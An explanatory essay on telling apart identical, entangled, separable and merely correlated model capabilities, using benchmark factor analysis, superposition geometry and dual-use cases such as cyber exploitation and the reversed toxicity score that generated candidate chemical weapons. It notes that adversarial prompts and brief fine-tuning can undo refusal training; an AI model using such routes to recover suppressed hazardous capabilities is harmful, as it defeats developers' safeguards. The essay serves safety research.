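# When two model capabilities are the same capability and when they are only correlated

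## What is a capability, and when would two of them be one?

A capability is something a model can do, such as translate a letter, add two numbers, or find a mistake in a program. Developers and regulators describe models largely by listing their capabilities. Many of the capabilities that worry them are dual-use, meaning usable for both beneficial and harmful ends. Developers often make the separability claim, which is that they can remove or withhold a harmful capability without losing the related benign one. Critics often reply that the two are the same capability under different names.

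A current example comes from software security, where a vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and exploiting it means turning that flaw into a working attack. While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, according to a company post quoted by ITPro. Anthropic reported that the later Claude Opus 5 had improved at identifying vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind the company's Mythos 5 at exploiting them. According to SecurityWeek, the company presents that gap as deliberate, since it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks.

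A critic can cite Anthropic's own description of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model's security skills, which came from general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. It said the same gains made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) discuss the more general objection that knowledge in a large model is so diffuse and interconnected that nobody can remove the hazardous part without damaging general reasoning. They concede that perfect removal is difficult, but answer that making a capability harder to bring out is still worthwhile.

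"These skills are interconnected" is a weaker complaint than "these skills are one", because interconnected skills might still be separated with some effort or loss, which is impossible if they are a single skill. To tell which complaint fits a given case, we need to know what kind of object has the capability and what having it consists of.

### What a language model consists of

A language model is built around a mathematical function that contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The function takes in text as a list of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text. Ordinary software around the function turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

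The function computes layer after layer of intermediate numbers, called activations, which change with every input while the weights stay fixed. Researchers can alter either. Changes to the weights last, but adding something to the activations steers the model only while it is being added. This is why Siddiqui and colleagues hold that steering can hide a capability but can't remove it.

Training sets the weights. In pretraining, a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the actual next token scores slightly higher. Nobody builds in arithmetic or chemistry as a separate component. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, more targeted set of material, such as good answers to questions or examples of refusals. One common kind, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's judgements about which of two answers is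 better.

### Being able to do something

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin ask what people mean when they say that a model "can" do something. Their answer adapts an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do X if she would do X were she to try.

Simple definitions of a capability include too much. One correct answer proves little, since a program that emitted tokens at random would eventually produce any answer. Success therefore has to be reliable, though not in every setting, because a model that fails with one wording of a question may succeed with another. Reliable success in some setting is still not enough, because a model that has memorised the answers to a test will pass it every time without having the skill it was meant to measure.

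Their definition is therefore conditional. A model is able to do X, on a given test of X, if under some set of background conditions, outputs best explained as directed at doing X reliably succeed at X across the test's questions. For short, they say that the model "tries" to do X when its output is best explained this way, without attributing a will to the model.

An evaluator can test whether an output was an attempt at X by changing the input. If it was, the output should change only when the input changes in a way that matters to X. For example, if a model that answers 57 to "23 + 34" is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. If the prompt began with an instruction to answer 57 to every question, and the model still answers 57 after 23 is replaced with 24, its original answer was correct but was not an attempt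 at addition. An evaluator who follows Harding and Sharadin discards such outputs and measures the success rate among the rest, treating that rate with some suspicion if few outputs remain.

Background conditions are everything in the set-up other than the model, including the wording of the prompt, any worked examples placed before the question, the rule for picking tokens, and the surrounding software. The definition requires only that the model succeed under some background conditions, so a failure with one prompt doesn't show that the capability is missing. It is therefore much harder to show that a model lacks a capability than to show that it has one.

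A test is a proxy that someone chose for a capability, made up of a set of questions and a rule for what counts as success. Harding and Sharadin imagine checking whether a man can tell Ming vases from forgeries by showing him only vases of the Yuan dynasty. How far his results apply to Ming vases depends on how similar the two kinds are. Claims that two capabilities are one need the same care, because two carelessly chosen tests may overlap so much that their results could hardly differ. The study of convergent and discriminant validity exists to catch this problem.

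Other papers define capabilities differently. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, as opposed to a benchmark's name or one lucky success. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when performance, averaged over a range of questions and prompts, stays above a baseline and survives small rewordings. A model that can do something only under one odd prompt might fail by that standard and pass by Harding and Sharadin's. *The Master Key Hypothesis* does, however, call a capability "latent" if prompting or steering can bring it out, and "absent" if only further training can supply it. When testing for a harmful capability, it seems right to search for any prompt that elicits it, since an attacker can choose the prompt.

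### Tending to, knowing how, being able to

Propensity is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it could do. Harding and Sharadin argue that fine-tuning on human feedback mostly changes propensity. It changes the weights little compared with earlier training, and the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's outputs. Further fine-tuning also easily undoes its effects, and adversarial prompts get around them. On their view, the model tries less often but succeeds about as often as before when it does try.

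A filter on the outputs changes even less. If it catches every harmful answer, the model and filter together can't deliver one, but the model keeps all its capabilities. So when a model finds flaws for a user but declines to exploit them, the difference reflects its propensities. It doesn't show whether finding and exploiting flaws are one capability or two.

Perfect refusal is a problem for the definition. Suppose a man has a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would get one if he tried to take it, but he can't try, so most people would say he can't take one. The philosopher Keith Lehrer published this case in 1968, and Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that it still defeats conditional definitions, including a repaired version that Harding and Sharadin keep in reserve. A model would be in the man's position if its fine-tuning had worked so well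 that no prompt could make it attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but we would still want to say that it had lost the ability.

Engineers can work around the puzzle, without solving it, by including retraining in the stated conditions. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish suppressing a capability, which only hides it, from removing it. If brief fine-tuning brings the capability back, the developer had only suppressed it. Harding and Sharadin likewise accept success after a small amount of fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the original model already had an ability. Deciding how much fine-tuning counts as brief still takes judgement, because enough training will teach a model almost anything from scratch.

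Two activities can draw on the same knowledge without being the same capability. Virology is essential to designing vaccines, and Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the same knowledge can help someone make a pathogen. But each activity requires much more than the shared facts, and a model might recite those facts and still fail at both. Deleting facts from a model also doesn't guarantee that it loses a capability, since it may be able to infer the missing facts from benign material that the developer left in place.

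### Three ways to be the same

The claim that capabilities A and B are the same can mean three things. It can mean that the two descriptions refer to one task, so the same inputs call for the same outputs. It can mean that one mechanism produces both, where a mechanism is the parts of a network that produce a given performance, together with the computation they carry out. Or it can mean that A and B respond alike to interventions, so whatever damages or improves one does the same to the other. People switch between these meanings without noticing, though the claim can be true in one sense and false in another.

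Different mechanisms can produce the same performance. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored highly on standard tests of whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Harding and Sharadin recount that in 2019 McCoy and colleagues traced much of this success to three rules of thumb, one of which was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT's performance dropped when McCoy and colleagues built examples where the rules gave wrong answers. On the original tests, judging logic and matching words had been hard to tell apart.

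Two models can also perform the same but respond differently to intervention. For example, both might fail every question on a hazardous topic, but a little fine-tuning restores one to its old score and does not improve the other. A tester could not have learned from their earlier answers that one developer had suppressed the capability and the other had removed it. Siddiqui and colleagues criticize current benchmarks for often missing this difference.

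A single mechanism can serve tasks with opposite right answers. For example, the part of a program that estimates how poisonous a molecule is can help one user avoid poisons and another find them.

In the dispute between developer and critic, the response to interventions should matter most, because the developer is predicting what will happen to B when she acts on A. Facts about shared mechanism are evidence for or against her prediction, sometimes strong evidence. The task descriptions determine only what she should measure.

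Dependence between tasks can pass for sameness, and here too intervening helps. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, defines capability on a task X by what happens when the experimenter takes control of X's prerequisites:

Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

Here X = 1 means success, A is the state of the prerequisite tasks, and "do" indicates that the experimenter sets that state rather than just observing it. The experimenter measures success without help, with correct answers to the prerequisites, and with false answers to them. Consider a model that misreads charts and so fails arithmetic questions about them. Its scores on reading and arithmetic may rise and fall together. But it may get every sum right when given the correct readings, which would mean it could already do the arithmetic.

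The dependence also runs only one way. Ruining the model's chart reading will ruin its arithmetic about charts, but ruining its arithmetic may leave its chart reading intact. An experimenter who ran only the first test would wrongly conclude that the two are one capability.

### Four relations between capabilities

Using interventions as the standard, we can replace the loose terms "same" and "different" with four relations. In the table, A and B are capabilities of one model, each with its own test.

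| Relation | What an intervention on A does to B |
|---|---|
| Identical | B changes to match, whatever the intervention |
| Entangled | B tends to change too, because A and B share structure in this model, but they are distinct and some intervention could move them apart |
| Separable | A stated method removes A, and B loses no more than a stated, acceptable amount |
| Merely correlated | B need not change at all; the two vary together across models through a common cause, such as more training data |

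The claim that A and B are the same capability means that no possible intervention can change one without changing the other. No number of failed attempts to separate them can prove this claim, but one method that cleanly separates them refutes it. So if a developer tries three methods and all of them fail, neither the developer nor a critic can conclude from those failures that A and B are the same capability.

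To count as a counterexample, however, a change to a system must alter what the model could do if it were set to do it, which is the reason to distinguish capability from propensity. A filter that blocks answers about A but allows answers about B would "separate" any two things with different names, and so would training a model to refuse one kind of request.

The table's rows are not mutually exclusive. Entangled capabilities may be separable with some loss of performance, and much of the argument between developers and critics is about the size of that loss. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, measured it in one case. They trained a neural network to predict a harmless property of molecules, lipophilicity, which is the tendency to dissolve in an oily liquid rather than in water. Then they labeled the molecules with the highest values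 "sensitive" and tried to worsen the network's predictions for those alone. Predicting well for the sensitive molecules and predicting well for the rest are distinct capabilities, but both depend on the same parameters.

They tried three methods. Leaving the sensitive molecules out of the training data did not reduce accuracy on them when they made up a tenth or a half of the total, because the network extrapolated from the rest. Adding random error to the measured values tended to hurt predictions everywhere. Swapping the sensitive molecules for others of similar structure worked best. At full strength, with a tenth of the data sensitive, it cut the correlation between predicted and true rankings by 100 per cent in the sensitive region and by 12 per cent elsewhere. With half the data sensitive, the correlations fell by 77 and 38 per cent. With nine-tenths sensitive, the correlation fell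 to slightly below zero in the sensitive region and by 60 per cent elsewhere.

The two capabilities can't be separated by omission at the smaller shares. They can be separated by substitution if the user can accept a 12 per cent loss, but probably not if the loss is 60 per cent. Campbell and colleagues attribute the spillover to shared parameters, which is what we would expect if the capabilities were entangled. Calling two capabilities "separable" or "inseparable" is a finding only if one states the method and how much loss is tolerated.

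A measure of how hard it is to separate two capabilities should also include how well the separation survives retraining. Campbell and colleagues retrained the spoiled networks on clean sensitive data. When nine-tenths of the original set was sensitive, about a tenth of the clean data was enough to restore accuracy, whichever method they had used. When half of the set was sensitive, the substituted version resisted retraining considerably better, provided the adversary had no more than half of the clean data. A network that predicts one chemical property is far simpler than a language model that writes software, so the percentages won't carry over.

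### One predictor, two purposes

Identity is hard to prove, but drug design offers a case in which one can more or less read it off the arithmetic. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published it in 2022, and Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, presents their account. Ekins's company had a program that invents molecules. Other models score each candidate for its activity against a disease target and for its toxicity, and the scores guide the program towards better candidates. Schematically,

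score(x) = a(x) − w · t(x)

where a(x) is the predicted activity of molecule x, t(x) its predicted toxicity, and w a positive number that sets how heavily toxicity counts against it. Asked by the organisers of a Swiss arms control conference to talk about possible misuse, the team turned the minus into a plus. In under six hours the program generated 40,000 molecules that met the threshold the team had set, known chemical warfare agents among them. All of this took place on a computer. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) notes that the exercise involved no physical molecules.

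The drug designer and the poisoner use the same toxicity predictor, t, so "predicting toxicity in order to avoid it" and "predicting toxicity in order to seek it" describe one capability. Sorting a set of molecules by t gives a single list, which the designer reads from one end and the poisoner from the other. If t errs by some amount on a molecule, both versions of the score err by w times that amount, in opposite directions. An intervention on t as a whole therefore makes the predictor more or less accurate for both users and could not favour one of them.

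The phrase "as a whole" matters in that sentence because a designer mostly needs to know that a candidate is too toxic to pursue, whereas someone looking for a weapon cares about the ordering among the most toxic molecules. A predictor that was accurate in general but useless at the extreme might therefore serve the designer better than the poisoner. Campbell and colleagues hope to make such a predictor possible, but they haven't shown it for toxicity. Their substitution method also flattens predictions in the sensitive region, so a dangerous molecule could look tolerable, and they say that accurate toxicity predictors are critical to preventing accidental harm from newly generated compounds. Whether the example involves one capability or two depends on how the task is described. There is one capability over the whole set of molecules, but there are two entangled ones if the molecules are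 divided by how toxic they are, and nobody has yet measured what would be lost by separating them.

The goal differs, because it depends on the sign in front of w, which is outside the predictor and can be changed by whoever runs the program. Generative methods work with either sign of what they optimise, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, and the team demonstrated how easily the program can be redirected. Nobody tested whether any of the new structures was as toxic as t predicted. The search may also differ, because the program explores a different range of molecules when the sign is reversed, and it could in principle be good at inventing plausible candidates in one range and poor at it in the other.

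The two uses differ most in their later, real-world steps. Campbell and colleagues describe misuse as a chain that runs from design through manufacture and testing to deployment, with a barrier at each link that takes expertise or resources to overcome. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, add that older chemical weapons remain easier to make than newly invented ones would be, so a list of novel candidates helps less than it might seem to. However, the team warned that many companies synthesise chemicals to order and that, as King's College London reports, few checks would stop a dangerous order. How much risk the predictor adds depends on those links, but the size of that risk doesn't affect whether the two uses draw on one capability.

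An engineer can point to t in that program and to the sign in front of it. Language models seldom have parts this clearly bounded, so researchers who want to know whether two capabilities are one have to work from less direct evidence, mostly test scores.

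## Do scores that rise together across models show a single capability?

A language model that does well on one test usually does well on others. The research group Epoch AI ranked models by their scores on a range of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and compared the rankings in pairs. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The median for benchmarks from the same field, such as mathematics, differed by only 0.11 from the median for benchmarks from different fields.

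Figures like these seem to support the critic of the separability claim. If scores on a hazardous task and a useful task rise together across many models, one capability may lie behind both. Psychologists have argued for over a century about the same inference from people's test scores.

### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence", or g, explained it. Factor analysis grew out of this work. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The analyst assumes that every score is a weighted sum of a few hidden quantities, called factors, plus something peculiar to the test:

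score on test i = L_i1 · f_1 + L_i2 · f_2 + … + e_i

The factors f differ from model to model. Each test has its own weights L, called loadings, which are the same for every model. The last term, e_i, covers luck and whatever only test i measures. The analyst sees only the scores and looks for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between tests. For example, if two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on one factor and share nothing else, they should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

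Analysts have to judge how many factors to keep. One common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance (spread in the scores) than the corresponding factor from a same-sized table of random numbers. Analysts also use judgement to name each factor, based on which tests load on it. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive. A factor named "reasoning" is a pattern in the scores, and finding out what produces it in the models takes further research.

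Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied the method to 29 language models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token of ordinary text) and reasoning. Together the factors accounted for 82 per cent of the variance (33, 31 and 17 per cent respectively, rounded). The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models, but a second method grouped the tasks in much the same way.

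Larger models scored higher on all three factors, but models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling. This divergence is more relevant than the number of factors to whether two capabilities are the same, because it suggests that fine-tuning may move them in opposite directions. The evidence is only suggestive, since the models also differed in many other ways.

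### One factor, or three, or eight

Studies of newer models mostly find one dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations that had scores for all 12 benchmarks on a public leaderboard from July 2026. Parallel analysis again supported one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the largest accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variance the benchmarks shared.

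Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a weaker version of the pattern. It uses principal component analysis, a related method that does not separate out the variation specific to each test. The first component explained about half the variance. Models scored high on a second component, of borderline significance, if they were good at acting as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise finds that one number per model predicts most scores well, although which of two models scores higher can depend on the field.

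The number of factors also depends on choices that have little to do with the models, so it cannot be relied on to show how many capabilities a model has. Zhu notes that *From Benchmarks to Skills* found eight factors, using 60 models, 44 benchmarks and a more permissive rule for keeping factors. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks. In the raw scores, the largest factor accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance. After Kearns rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for their S-shaped growth with model size, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent. A similar rescaling of Zhu's data instead raised the largest factor's share to 91.8 per cent.

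### What scale does to a correlation

Suppose that every model's score on a harmful task, A, and on a benign task, B, has this form:

A = C + a  
B = C + b

Suppose two scores are C + a and C + b. The shared term C stands for scale and data, because bigger models trained on more text tend to score higher on everything. The terms a and b are each specific to one score, and are unrelated to C and to each other. If C has a variance of 9 across models and a and b each have a variance of 1, then each score has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. The scores vary together only through C, so their covariance is 9 and their correlation is 9/10, or 0.9.

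Among models with the same C, scores differ only in their private terms, so the correlation is 0. A tester who looked at all the models would think A and B almost interchangeable, but one who looked only at models of the same size, trained on the same data, could not use a score on A to predict the score on B. A and B need not share a mechanism for this to happen. A company could sell two separate networks as one product, and their scores would still correlate at 0.9 if its budget for both grew together.

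How strongly scores correlate depends on which models are in the sample. Epoch AI warns that a benchmark whose models date from 2019 to 2025 will correlate with almost anything, because models so far apart in time rank the same way on nearly every test. Researchers try to correct for this by subtracting the score predicted by a model's size or release date from its actual score, then correlating the remainders. Kearns did this for size, and Zhu and Krakauer (2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*) did it for release date.

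| Study | Data | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Size | Mean correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Release date | Share of first component | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Release date | Share of first factor | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Zhu's drop of 14.9 points is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Still, substantial correlation remains after the adjustment in all three studies, though it may not reflect a shared capability.

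But size and date are imperfect stand-ins for C. If a stand-in captures half of C's variance, 4.5 of the original 9 remains, and the adjusted scores correlate at 4.5/5.5, or 0.82, even though a and b are unrelated. In Kearns's data, size explained between 12 and 52 per cent of the variation in each task. A leftover correlation of 0.48 could therefore come from another common cause that nobody measured, such as better training data.

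Adjusting for compute, the amount of calculation that went into training, can also hide a shared mechanism. Extra compute might raise both scores by improving one mechanism that serves both tasks. Models with equal compute would then have mechanisms of similar quality, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the connection. Similarly, among cars with the same engine, top speed and towing power might be unrelated because they vary with body shape and gearing, even though the engine powers both. So a correlation after adjustment, whether zero or high, doesn't show whether two capabilities share a mechanism. Kearns accepts that observational data of this kind can't support causal claims, and suggests intervening on the networks.

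Subtracting the general factor can also make the remaining correlations negative by arithmetic alone. Krakauer removed the first component from five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. Krakauer reads the more stable of these as probable signs of real dissociations in how models compute. But because the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component, each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, which by itself forces the average correlation to about −1/4. Some pairs departed from that average, notably competition mathematics and graduate-level science at +0.59, but with only 19 models this is weak evidence.

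### Three theories that fit the same scores

Psychologists who accept Spearman's correlations still disagree about what causes them. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical summary from g as a cause of high scores, and cites theorists who accept the summary but deny that such a cause exists. At least three explanations can account for the correlation of 0.9 in our example.

Spearman's account is that there is one underlying ability. C is then something real inside the test-taker, and every test draws on it.

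Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on many small components, and that tests correlate because their components overlap. If there are 100 independent components of equal variance and each test uses a random 90 of them, two tests will share about 81 and so correlate at about 81/90, or 0.9. Even so, there may be no component that every test uses. With fifty tests, the expected number of such components is 100 × 0.9^50, or about half of one.

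Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006 that abilities start out unrelated and help one another to grow, as reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier. In a simplified version with two abilities,

A = p + mB  
B = q + mA

where p and q are unrelated starting endowments of equal variance, and m is how much each ability adds to the other. Solving the two equations gives a correlation of 2m/(1 + m²), which is 0.9 when m is about 0.63.

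Each of the three accounts can also explain a larger set of tests in which every pair of scores correlates at about 0.9. A factor analyst would find one dominant factor in each case and could not tell from the correlations which account was true.

Interventions could distinguish these explanations. If a single general ability drives the scores, damaging it should lower all of them. If Thomson is right, a developer could in principle find the roughly nine components that A uses and B does not, and damage only those. If the abilities merely helped each other develop, she might be able to remove A from the finished model and leave B intact, even though B would have turned out worse without A during development. Researchers turn to selective damage because the same correlation of 0.9 is compatible with capabilities that are nearly identical, entangled or separable.

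Scores can also rise together across language models because developers work separately on each ability and customers want all of them, a cause with no close parallel in people. Epoch AI calls this a "contingent" world and contrasts it with a "deep" one, in which a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes the uneven Claude profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. In a contingent world, a developer could limit a harmful capability by no longer funding work on it.

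### One name, two abilities

So far we have assumed that a test measures what its name suggests. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described how to check this. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). In Kearns's example, if a mathematics benchmark correlates no better with another mathematics benchmark than with a history quiz, we have no evidence of a distinct mathematical ability. Campbell and Fiske also wanted each ability measured by more than one method, since two tests may agree only because they share a format.

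Haznitrama and colleagues' visual puzzle test showed roughly the right pattern, correlating at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another benchmark of abstract puzzles, and at only 0.09 with an average of general benchmarks. But the 0.87 is based on six models, and their card-sorting test of mental flexibility correlated at just 0.24 with an existing test of switching between tasks.

Researchers who skip these checks may assume that tests measure the same ability because they share a name, or different abilities because their names differ. Psychologists call these errors the jingle fallacy and the jangle fallacy, respectively.

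The jingle fallacy is a risk with words like "safety" and "cyber". *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) finds that three benchmarks of agent safety rank the same 18 models differently, so a model near the top of one can be near the bottom of another. The cyber index in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mostly reflects how well models build exploits, so a developer who lowered a model's score on it could not conclude that the model had become worse at finding flaws.

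*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) offers a likely case of the jangle fallacy, in which one thing is mistaken for two because it has two names. The paper correlated benchmarks of alignment with human preferences against a general capability score. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which rates a model's conversation. For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and two American college entrance tests of mathematics correlate at about 0.82. MT-Bench, though labelled a test of "alignment", therefore measured little that capability tests had missed. However, it also correlated at 0.80 with training compute, so a common cause could explain much of its correlation with general capability.

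Labels such as "harmful" and "benign" need the same treatment. Suppose a developer has multiple-choice tests of hazardous and benign biology, and scores on the two correlate at 0.9. To find out whether "hazardous" describes a distinct capability, she should also test both subjects by a second method, such as long practical problems. If the two hazardous tests correlate at only 0.5 with each other, but each correlates at 0.9 with the benign test in its own format, the scores reflect format more than hazard. If those numbers are reversed, she has some evidence that the label marks a real difference.

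Real data on hazardous tests are still sparse. *FUSE* (2026) scored 12 models on hazardous knowledge and on defence against hazardous requests. The defence score correlated at 0.87 with a simple refusal rate, as expected for two measures of one behaviour. Defence and knowledge correlated at 0.56, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.02 to 0.88, so the relation could be anywhere from negligible to strong. Refusal is also a propensity, not a capability. Small samples can also produce spurious correlations. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, two safety measures correlated at −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but at +0.02 across 18.

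### Forecasts, and where to intervene

Correlations between scores are useful for forecasting. Zhu withheld each of four benchmarks that imitate paid work and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, and a set of three factors for 81 per cent, even though the four benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Kearns used the weaker four-fifths of models to predict the strongest fifth's scores on a task. The average squared error was 3.56 using model size alone and 1.16 using factors estimated from other tasks. An evaluator could likewise use a new model's scores on benign tasks to estimate its score on a hazardous one before running an expensive or risky test.

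Forecasting a new model's score on capability A from its score on capability B assumes that the model was developed in the same way as earlier ones. A developer breaks that assumption if she filters hazardous material out of the training data or removes a capability after training. Even if A and B correlated at 0.9 in earlier models, the forecast of A could then be far too high. She also can't use that correlation to predict how much of B the model will lose if she removes A.

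Correlations across models can help researchers choose which pairs of capabilities to study. If a harmful and a benign score stay close among models of similar size and date, and across test formats, the pair is a good candidate for an intervention because a shared mechanism is still a possible explanation. Models that depart from the usual relation are also worth studying. Claude Opus 5 may be one, since it has a gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. An evaluator could give it a little training on exploitation in a controlled setting and measure how quickly the gap closes.

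## If two capabilities use the same parts of a network, are they the same?

Test scores don't show whether one mechanism serves two tasks, so researchers also look inside a single model and compare the parts each task uses. They first have to decide what counts as a part. It could be a large component, a single number inside a component, a pattern spread over many numbers, or a connection between components. Two tasks may share parts of one kind but none of another.

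### Features as directions

We can picture the activations in one layer of a language model, often thousands of numbers, as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Each number is the activation of one neuron, and many neurons in language models respond to a mixture of unrelated things. This makes a model harder to interpret than it would be if each neuron stood for one recognisable property of the text.

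Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, look for such properties in directions instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being written in French, and each feature has its own direction in the space. The activations h are then a sum:

h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + … + x_d w_d

Here w_1 is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of feature 1, and x_1 is how strongly that feature is present. A later layer can read the feature by measuring how far h extends along w_1. If the directions are all at right angles, every reading is exact.

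A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features in a layer than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. Because the directions overlap, the features interfere with one another, so the presence of one slightly disturbs the readings of others.

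Networks can tolerate interference between features that share the same parts because most features are absent from most inputs. If two unrelated features each appear in 1 per cent of inputs, they appear together in only 0.01 per cent, so they rarely interfere with each other. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) uses interference to explain why a model can lose old abilities when a developer fine-tunes it on something new.

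Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. The researchers said it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks, but later researchers have assumed that much of it does. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), for example, describes production models as being in "strong superposition".

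### Three features in two dimensions

The consequences for removing a capability are already visible with three features in a plane, an example that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The three directions are at 120 degrees to one another:

w_1 = (1, 0)  
w_2 = (−0.5, 0.87)  
w_3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The cosine of the angle between any two arrows is −0.5. Suppose that features are never negative and that only feature 2 is present, with strength 1. Then h = w_2, and the readings along the three directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Networks commonly contain a step called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns these readings into 0, 1 and 0, which match the features' true strengths. So two dimensions can hold three features without error if only one is present at a time. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and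 h is zero, just as it is when no feature is present.

Now suppose a developer deletes feature 1 by removing the w_1 component from every activation. This also changes w_2 to (0, 0.87), which is about 87 per cent of its original length, since √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87. The vector w_3 shrinks by the same proportion. A later layer that still reads along the old w_2 now gets 0.75 instead of 1.

The deletion does more damage to inputs that contain both feature 2 and feature 3. Before the deletion, h was w_2 + w_3 = (−1, 0), and each feature gave a weak but usable reading of 0.5. h lay entirely along the deleted direction, so the deletion reduced it to zero.

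The three features are distinct, since any of them can be present without the others, but deleting one harms the rest, so they are entangled in the sense used earlier. The harm also depends on how the developer deletes the feature. She could instead take the reading for feature 1 after the ReLU and subtract only that much of w_1. On an input that contains only feature 2 or only feature 3, that reading is zero, so she would subtract nothing and do no damage.

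No arrangement of three directions in a plane has less total overlap than the triangle. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the sum of squared cosines over all ordered pairs of d directions in m dimensions. For three directions in two dimensions, the bound is 1.5. The triangle meets it exactly, since each of its six ordered pairs contributes 0.25.

Flattening one direction affects other features less in a larger space. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound allows a typical cosine as low as 0.03, and at that cosine flattening one feature's direction would shorten another feature by less than a thousandth. But a capability probably uses many features. If a developer flattened 100 of the 1,000 dimensions, a randomly placed direction would keep about 95 per cent of its length. If the developer flattened 500, it would keep about 71 per cent.

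However, trained networks don't place features at random. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that interference strengthens the signal, which produces clusters of related meanings like those in real language models. People often write about hazardous and benign material from one field in the same documents, so we might expect their features to overlap more than most, even when the hazardous and benign tasks have different requirements.

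### Which features are really there?

In these toy cases the researcher knows the directions. In a language model she has to estimate them, and a common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that she trains on activations recorded from the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the method. One half of the autoencoder converts the activations h into a longer list of numbers, c, most of them zero. The other half rebuilds h from a "dictionary" of directions:

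h ≈ c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + c_3 d_3 + …

Training minimises the error in rebuilding h plus a penalty proportional to |c_1| + |c_2| + |c_3| + …. The error term makes the autoencoder preserve information, and the penalty favours representing each activation with few directions. If superposition theory is right, the directions the autoencoder learns should resemble the network's own features.

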